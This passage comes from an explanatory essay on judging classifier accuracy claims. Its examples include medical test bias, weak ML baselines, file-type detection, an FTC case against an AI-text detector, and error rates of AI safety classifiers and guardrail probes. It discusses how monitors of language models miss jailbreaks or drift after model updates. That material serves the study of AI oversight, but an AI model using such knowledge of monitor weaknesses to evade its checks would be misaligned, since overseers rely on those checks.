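| Different methods of confirming positive and negative results | 1999 | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 86 |
| Data collected retrospectively | 2006 | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | 88 |
| Patients not recruited consecutively | 2006 | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 88 |
| Patients included because they had been referred for the test | 2006 | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 93 |

The last column gives the ratios in more familiar terms. Suppose that in a study with separate controls, a test correctly classifies 90 percent of the sick and 90 percent of the healthy. Its diagnostic odds ratio is 9 × 9 = 81. Dividing by 3 gives 27, which corresponds to a test that correctly classifies about 84 percent of each group. The drop could also be limited to the sick, since a recall of 75 percent with an unchanged false-alarm rate of 10 percent also gives 27.

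When a test's accuracy is near 100 percent and the drop is split evenly between the two groups, dividing by a relative odds ratio multiplies both error rates by roughly the square root of that ratio. For a test that is right about 99.3 percent of each group, dividing by 3 would raise the error rate from 0.7 to 1.2 percent. Across the interval from 2.0 to 4.5, the new error rate would range from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. This only illustrates the scale, because nobody has shown that the medical averages apply to file classifiers.

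The figure of 4.9 is much less certain than 3.0 because it comes from five studies in two meta-analyses that disagreed. Using severe cases and healthy controls made a blood test for bacterial infection look far better, but had much less effect on the results for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

### Faults that the odds ratio hides

A fault in a study can raise both the measured recall and the measured false-alarm rate without changing the diagnostic odds ratio. This happens when researchers confirm positive results more often than negative ones. Suppose a test is right about 80 of 100 sick people and 80 of 100 healthy people. The researchers confirm all 100 positive results with a reliable but unpleasant procedure, but only a random quarter of the 100 negative ones. They count 80 detected cases, 5 missed cases, 20 false alarms and 20 correct negatives. Recall appears to be 94 percent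 instead of 80, and the false-alarm rate 50 percent instead of 20, but the odds ratio is 16 either way. The 2006 review's finding that incomplete confirmation had no consistent effect is therefore not evidence that the fault is harmless.

Jaeschke and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots in which patients with reassuring scans were less likely to have an angiogram, the X-ray examination that served as the reference. If "high" and "intermediate" scan results count as positive, the false-alarm rate among patients with usable angiograms is 48 percent. The investigators also followed 150 untreated patients who had reassuring scans but no usable angiogram, and none developed signs of a clot within a year. Including those patients lowers the false-alarm rate to 37 percent. Recall stays at 82 percent because all 150 counted as free of clots.

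Reviews also provide evidence on reweighting's assumption that recall and the false-alarm rate don't change with prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a significant association between prevalence and one of these rates. The false-alarm rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each extra point of prevalence. At that rate, if prevalence rose from 10 to 30 percent, the false-alarm rate would rise by 2 to 10 points, enough to make a projection unreliable for any test with a low error rate.

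### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines the baselines used in published evaluations, as the medical reviews examined the patients. It covers neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. These networks produce numbers, such as the speed of the water at each point, instead of categories. But their developers, like those of classifiers, have to show that they improve on existing methods, in this case mainly by running faster.

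The review counts a baseline as weak if it breaks either of two rules. The first is that researchers must compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run much faster on a coarser grid, with some loss of accuracy, so it is unfair to compare a fast but rough neural network with a solver at its slowest and most precise setting. The second rule is that the standard solver must be efficient for the equation being solved. For classifiers, the counterpart of the first rule would be to compare the recall of two detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

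McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared speed or a similar measure of computing effort, and 76 of these reported that machine learning did better. They judged that 60 of the 76, or 79 percent, used a weak baseline, 2 were doubtful and 14 passed. Of the 60, 25 used an inefficient solver, and the other 35 broke only the rule that methods must be compared at equal accuracy. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure about an article, they passed it.

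McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that choosing the best solver for an equation is hard even for specialists, so other experts might dispute some of the 25. They tested their judgment by repeating the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the neural network. One network, reported to be 24 times faster than a standard solver, was 10 times slower than a better solver. Another network's lead shrank from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 7. They picked mainly highly cited articles on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

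The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements, as one would expect if weak baselines produce many of the large ones. Readers therefore have reason to check the baseline most carefully when the claimed gain is very large.

The review also checked whether unfavourable results were going unreported. In a random sample of articles on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts reported experimental results: 220 reported only favourable results, 12 reported both kinds, and none reported only unfavourable ones. McGreivy and Hakim then drew 60 articles about a type of network known to be slower than standard solvers. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts mentioned speed or the amount of computation relative to a standard solver, compared with 61 of the 76 abstracts of articles that claimed an advantage. Some researchers working on the slower networks may have been interested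 in something other than speed, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, anyone who searches this literature for speed comparisons will find mostly favourable ones.

### Machine learning against logistic regression

In medicine, the usual simple baseline for predicting a patient's outcome is logistic regression. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) pooled published comparisons of logistic regression and machine learning. *COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, a later debate article, reports that the two had the same average AUC in comparisons with a low risk of bias, and that machine learning scored higher only in those with a high risk.

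The debate article calls this "a potential advantage" of machine learning, but the flaws more likely created the lead. If information from the test cases leaks into training, a flexible method can exploit it more fully than a simple one, just as the larger models of program code gained more from duplicated files. The result agrees with Holte's and Hand's findings that simple methods came close to elaborate ones on standard datasets.

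Christodoulou and colleagues could not compare calibration because too few studies reported it. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20 percent of patients given a 20 percent risk have the outcome. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

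Newer reviews of single diseases show a similar pattern. *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy* (2026) covers a disorder in which the spine presses on the spinal cord in the neck. A regression model with three variables had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77 and held up in patients from elsewhere. Machine-learning models had AUCs as high as 0.93, but nobody had tested any of them on outside patients. One used 1,032 measurements from images with only about 80 outcome events, or 0.08 per measurement. With so few events per measurement, a model can easily find patterns that exist only in its training data. The higher AUCs might still be real, and testing the models on outside patients would show whether they are.

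### Classifiers in computer security

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common faults. Every paper had at least three. We should expect few papers to pass all ten checks. If each fault occurred independently in 40 percent of papers, only about 6 in 1,000 would have none.

Several of the ten faults concern baselines and test sets. "Sampling bias" means that the data don't represent the cases the classifier will be used on. It is common in malware detection because few public collections exist and researchers often combine different kinds of sources. "Inappropriate baseline" means that researchers compare their classifier with nothing, or only with very similar learned methods. Arp and colleagues also want comparisons with simple models and with tools that don't use machine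 learning.

They also object to performance measures that don't reflect how rare attacks are. On their artificial data, which has 100 harmless cases for every attack, a curve of recall against the false-alarm rate looks excellent even though precision is poor.

A fault in a paper doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong. Arp and colleagues say that sampling bias is often unavoidable, and they ask researchers to discuss it openly instead of pretending to remove it. They also ran experiments in four areas of security to see whether the faults matter. In some of these, comparison with simple, well-understood models showed that learned systems were needlessly complex.

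### Missing false-alarm rates

More recent audits cover classifiers that screen the text given to a language model, such as retrieved documents or the output of programs it uses. Nearly all of this text is harmless, so a prospective user needs to know the false-alarm rate at the filter's operating threshold.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against documents planted to mislead a model. Eight reported a false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, twelve did not, and the question didn't apply to the remaining one because its defence doesn't flag documents. The twelve seem to include one evaluation that gave a partial figure and one that gave only its target rate, so a lenient count would be ten. Only one evaluation reported a measure of ranking such as AUC.

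A smaller audit, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026), had a similar result. It examined six defences for this protocol, a standard that connects language models to outside tools. Three of the six papers gave a usable false-alarm rate. A fourth gave figures for its testing equipment, not the defence, and the other two gave no rate.

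Even the three usable rates are hard to compare. One defence wrongly refused between 2.35 and 29.41 percent of harmless tool servers, depending on which language model it ran on. Another had a rate of 0.9 percent at the strict threshold its developers highlighted and 38.9 percent at a permissive one. The third paper reported 3 to 10 percent for different models and 21.6 percent with all its protections switched on. An earlier version of that paper listed values above 90 percent as false positive rates, when they were the shares of harmless requests that the system had let through. A later version corrected the error, but anyone who had copied the old table would still have the wrong numbers.

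Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found another ambiguity in their own system, which can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. Its false-alarm rate is 11.70 percent if referrals count as alarms and 1.51 percent if only blocks do. Both rates are correct, but neither shows that the system referred 68.5 percent of all requests to a person. A rate for such a system means little without the share of referrals. Similarly, guesslang's score on plain text depended on whether it was allowed to answer "unknown".

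*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of similar detectors, shows one way to report results more usefully. It gives each detector's recall and false-alarm rate at its default threshold, and its recall at the threshold where 1 percent of harmless inputs set off an alarm. The researchers set that second threshold using the same harmless inputs they then tested the detector on. They point out that this favours the detectors, because a real user has to choose a threshold in advance. One test set has 585 harmless inputs, so its 1 percent threshold is based on only about six false alarms, and the rate on new inputs could easily be 0.5 or 2 percent.

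### Averages over different studies

Reviews compare different studies, and studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others. Experiments on a single classifier can avoid this problem. Researchers who recruit healthy controls may also have fewer patients, less experience or an earlier version of the test. The 2006 review adjusted for other design features, but it could not adjust for the many details the papers left out. Fewer than half, for instance, reported what happened to patients who dropped out.

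Comparing methods by their average results across studies can mislead. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen a blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83, and machine-learning models had 0.81, with a much wider range. Yet machine learning did slightly better in two studies that the review highlights because they tried both methods. The averages compare models built for different patients with different data, so comparisons within a study are better evidence about the methods, although there are few of them and the margins are small.

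Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş isolated the effect of one feature of a test set by comparing the same texts with and without a template. Nearly two-thirds of their test cases were texts placed inside one of five fixed templates, and the template alone revealed the right answer. Adding the template lowered the false-alarm rate from 21.2 to 3.2 percent and raised recall from 86.0 to 98.0 percent. Differences between studies can't explain that change, but the result covers only one system and one set of templates. Finding out how common such templates are would require a review.

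An average effect also can't correct the result of any one paper. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) pooled nine studies of a genetic test, four of which had recruited separate controls. Leaving out those four barely changed the estimated accuracy. Dividing the odds ratio by three, following the 1999 average, might have made the estimate worse. But the five remaining studies put the odds ratio anywhere from 69 to 1,130, so a threefold inflation could have gone unnoticed.

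## Observations of classifiers in use

All the evidence so far depends on cases that somebody chose for a test. In daily use, a classifier handles cases in the proportions in which they arrive, so the mix is not in dispute. But these cases rarely come with correct labels.

### Magika on junk mail

Soon after Google released Magika, the security specialist David Cannings ran it and the `file` command on 124,791 email attachments (*Testing Magika*, 2024). The attachments had accumulated over several years in a spam sinkhole, a mail system that exists only to collect junk. Each file's name was a code computed from its contents, so neither tool could use the extension as a hint.

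The `file` command identified 122,768 of the attachments as PDFs, so a baseline that always answers "PDF" would score about 98.4 percent. A useful comparison of classifiers therefore depends on the other 2,023 files. A classifier with 99.3 percent accuracy on this collection would make about 870 errors and could misidentify 43 percent of the files that aren't PDFs.

Magika found 65 documents in Rich Text Format (RTF), an old word-processor format, and `file` found 40. The 25 extra files are 0.02 percent of the collection, so they would change the headline accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, but they are 38 percent of the RTF files if Magika was right about all of them. Cannings shows the opening bytes of one of the extra files, which `file` described only as "data". The standard requires an RTF file to begin with `{\rtf`, but this one begins with `{\rt` followed by junk. Microsoft's software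 opens such files anyway, and attackers know this. Magika's benchmark left out malicious files, so this is some evidence, from one format, that it can recognise disguised ones. Magika also recognised three Java packages, while `file` recognised one.

`file` did better than Magika on rare archive formats. Cannings mentions nine archives in the ACE format and one in a format called BlakHole, and `file` identified them. Magika, which then supported 115 types, returned "unknown" for eight of the ten. It labelled one ACE archive a Flash animation and another a disk image. Jackson had worried about confident wrong labels for formats that Magika doesn't support. That happened twice here, but ten cases are too few to estimate a rate.

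Cannings had no independent labels. He compared the two tools and opened some of the files on which they differed, so his counts show how often the tools disagree and, for the files he opened, which one was right. Errors that both tools make are much harder to find this way. Neither tool recognised two PDFs that lacked the usual marker at the very start, and Cannings found them because Magika had returned no type at all. He would have had no reason to check them if both tools had given the same wrong type.

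His timings are also inconsistent. `file` took 77 seconds to process the whole collection and Magika took 22 minutes, or about 0.6 and 10.7 milliseconds per file, but his summary table lists 3 and 249 milliseconds. He concludes from the table that starting the program takes little time. But when he restarted Magika for each of 1,000 files, it took 232 milliseconds per file, so startup seems to account for most of that time.

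### Error counts at high volume

A small error rate can still produce many errors. Gmail runs Magika on at least 100 billion files a week. An error rate of 0.7 percent would mean at least 700 million errors a week, or more than 1,100 a second, and raising accuracy from 99.30 to 99.31 percent would remove at least 10 million of them. These figures only illustrate the scale, because Magika's actual error rate on Gmail's files could be well below 0.7 percent if most attachments are PDFs and photographs, which are easy to identify.

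Whether 700 million errors matter depends on what happens to the files afterwards, so Google's own measure of the benefit is more informative than a count of errors. Gmail can't practically run every malware scanner on every file, so it uses the file type to decide which to run. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that Magika sends the scanners for Microsoft Office documents several million files a day that the older tools or file extensions would not have sent there.

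Gmail handles 100 billion files a week, or about 14 billion a day, so these five million are about 0.035 percent of the total. A change that small would not show in an accuracy figure rounded to a whole percent. The estimate counts files scanned rather than malware caught, and it may include files that Magika wrongly took for Office documents. It also doesn't show how many Office documents Magika missed that the older methods would have sent to the scanners. Still, it compares Magika with the existing method on Gmail's own files, which the benchmark could not do.

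### Setting a bar from the costs of errors

Someone who knows roughly what each kind of error costs can calculate how good a classifier has to be. Let π again be the prevalence and a the false-alarm rate, and let m be the share of positives that the classifier misses. Let $C_m$ and $C_a$ be the costs of one miss and one false alarm, and t the cost of running the classifier on one case. The average cost per case is then

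$$\pi\, m\, C_m + (1-\pi)\, a\, C_a + t.$$

A new classifier is worth adopting if this total is lower than the same total for the existing method.

In an invented example, a company's mail filter checks a million attachments, including 1,000 scripts that it should block. The existing tool misses 200 scripts and blocks 100 harmless files. A learned classifier would miss 20 scripts. Each harmless file blocked costs 50 cents of somebody's time. The table shows how many harmless files the learned classifier can block before it costs the company more than the existing tool.

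| Cost of a missed script | Cost of the existing tool's errors | Cost of the new classifier's misses | False alarms it may raise | Its accuracy at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $250 | $20 | 460 | 99.95% |
| $5 | $1,050 | $100 | 1,900 | 99.81% |
| $20 | $4,050 | $400 | 7,300 | 99.27% |

The existing tool's accuracy is 99.97 percent in every row, so at its limit the new classifier is always less accurate but equally good value. If its accuracy is 99.3 percent, it makes 7,000 errors, 6,980 of them false alarms. That is far too many if a missed script costs $1 or $5, but just acceptable if it costs $20.

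Running time hardly affects this result unless people have to wait. When processing files in bulk, Magika takes about 5 milliseconds longer per file than `file`. Cannings mentions a rented machine with 16 processor cores for 73 cents an hour. At that price, the extra time for a million files costs about 6 cents, less than the cost of one false alarm. Starting the program afresh for each file adds about 81 milliseconds, or roughly a dollar per million files. But if someone earning $30 an hour actually lost those 81 milliseconds a million times, it would cost about $680, most of what the new classifier saves on misses in the $5 row.

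The average cost of a missed script is hard to estimate because most misses do no harm, but one might shut the company down for a week. The average therefore depends on rare events that nobody can estimate well. It can help to solve for the break-even cost instead. The classifier with 99.3 percent accuracy pays for itself if a missed script costs more than about $19 on average, so the company only has to judge whether the true average is above or below that.

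### Accuracy claims and the law

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a program that judges whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It advertised 98 percent accuracy, or 98.3 in some places, on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. It also said it had trained the program on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado.

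According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado neither built nor tested the classifier. Two students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and posted it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They also tested it on other kinds of text and published the results, but Workado advertised only the figure for academic text. The first column below comes from the students' own description (Sivesind and Winje, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*), and the second comes from the FTC.

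| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% |
| Recall for AI-written text | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| False alarms on human-written text | about 3% | about 4% |

The last row is calculated from the other figures, assuming that half of each test set was AI-written and that both non-academic figures come from the same test. If both assumptions hold, changing the type of text hardly affected false alarms, and nearly all the extra errors were AI-written texts misclassified as human-written.

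In its announcement, the FTC called 53 percent the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an official said that the product did no better than a coin toss. This confuses recall with accuracy. A coin toss would also wrongly accuse half of the human writers, while this program probably accused about one in 25. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the 53 percent more precisely, as the result for AI-generated text. Recall was the figure that mattered to Workado's main customers, marketers who wanted to know whether readers or search engines would recognise their AI-written copy, so for them the coin toss is a fair comparison. A teacher checking essays would care more about the 4 percent, and the 98.3 percent figure would not tell the teacher or the marketers anything useful.

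Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, final since August 2025, forbids it to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests that qualified people have conducted objectively, with methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The company must also keep records of:

- the sources of the test data and the share of each category in them
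- the steps it took to keep training cases out of the test
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected use
- the statistical analysis, including confusion tables.

The final order doesn't require Workado to publish any of this, although the proposed version, as the FTC's analysis describes it, would have made the company post a statement about its evidence online. Two advocacy groups asked for independent testing, but the FTC declined, saying the existing terms were enough.

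The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The article sets no minimum figure, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

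### Safety classifiers on real traffic

Few companies publish error rates from actual use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has done so for its classifiers that block conversations about, for example, chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in an automated test, the first version cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that on real traffic, the first version raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7 percent. The second version refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it increases computation by about 1 percent.

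That is about 500 refusals per million harmless queries instead of 3,800. Anthropic describes this as a drop of 87 percent, but the two rates come from different periods and different models. Anthropic had also said that the first version's increase was not statistically significant, so the true increase may have been much smaller than 0.38 points, which would make the improvement smaller too. The 0.05 percent figure is more reliable if it comes from a full month of traffic, since a month should contain enough queries to make sampling error negligible.

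Anthropic developed another classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect conversations about building nuclear weapons. Its published test figures are weak evidence about false alarms. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports a recall of 94.8 percent, no false alarms and an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures are consistent only if about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* says the test used more than 300 artificial prompts, so roughly 80 were harmless. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 80 cases is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent, about 75 times the rate that Anthropic measured for its other classifier on real traffic.

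Anthropic has since put the nuclear classifier into use, and its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says that early data suggest the classifier works well on real conversations. This is encouraging, but it isn't a rate that can be compared with the test results.

### A fixed threshold under a new model

A false-alarm rate measured on real traffic can also go out of date. Anthropic's second version begins with a probe on the language model's hidden states. The developer of a probe picks a score threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. Replacing the language model with a newer one changes the hidden states, so the same threshold may give a very different rate.

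In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless ones, and then swapped in an updated model without changing anything else. They tested 16 updates of publicly available models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Three of the results appear below.

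| Update | False alarms before | False alarms after | Recall before | Recall after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, basic version to chat version | 1.01% | 15.12% | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, chat versions | about 1% | about 2.3% | 77% | 84% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B, first chat version to second | about 1% | about 0.06% | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

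The AUC hardly changes because an update that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change their ranking, even though more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1 percent of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If all scores rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and 15 percent of harmless prompts set off an alarm. In Shire and Kim's data, the spread of the scores changed as well as the average. Together, the two changes accounted for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 percent of the 63 cases where Shire and Kim had registered the prediction in advance.

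A developer who monitors only the AUC would therefore notice almost nothing. In a wider set of comparisons that covered more layers of the models, an alarm based on AUC caught 2 percent of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Another check runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and estimates the false-alarm rate from their scores. It caught 92 percent of these cases and wrongly raised an alarm in about 10 percent of the other comparisons. In the first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels.

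It is less clear how often this happens with routine updates. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine comparisons, where the update mostly turned a basic model into a chat model. The other nine were mostly updates from one chat version or training stage to the next, and three of them shifted that much. The two groups also differed in prompt format, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update. A test on stored prompts covers only what the new model does to old cases, so the developer needs fresh prompts if users start to write different ones.

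### Misses that nobody reports

Anthropic could measure false alarms on real traffic because harmful requests are rare, so the share of all queries that a classifier flags is close to its false-alarm rate. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the 0.05 percent as the refusal rate on production traffic, not on harmless queries alone. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier caught them all, they would account for 0.01 of those 0.05 percentage points. The flagged share is therefore an upper limit on false alarms, and measuring it requires no labeled queries.

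Recall is harder to measure in use, because somebody has to find the harmful requests that the classifier missed. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 5 percent of those, then one request in two million is a miss. A team that reads 10,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 0.5 percent chance of finding one.

User complaints are a better guide to false alarms than to misses. People notice when a filter blocks a harmless attachment, and some of them will say so. Someone who receives a malicious file may never find out, or may find out months later without connecting it to the filter. A classifier that gets worse at catching harmful content can therefore seem to improve. After the last update in Shire and Kim's table, users would have seen almost all the false alarms disappear, but they would not have known that the probe now caught half as many harmful prompts.

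The developer can also look for misses by running a second tool on the same cases and labelling the disagreements, as Cannings did on a small scale, though this overlooks errors that both tools share. Later information can reveal other misses, such as when an antivirus company recognises a file that the classifier let through last month. The developer can also plant cases with known answers and count how many the classifier catches, which measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of case planted. A company that tested `file` with well-formed RTF documents would probably have found that it recognised every one, and would not have learned about the 25 in Cannings's collection.
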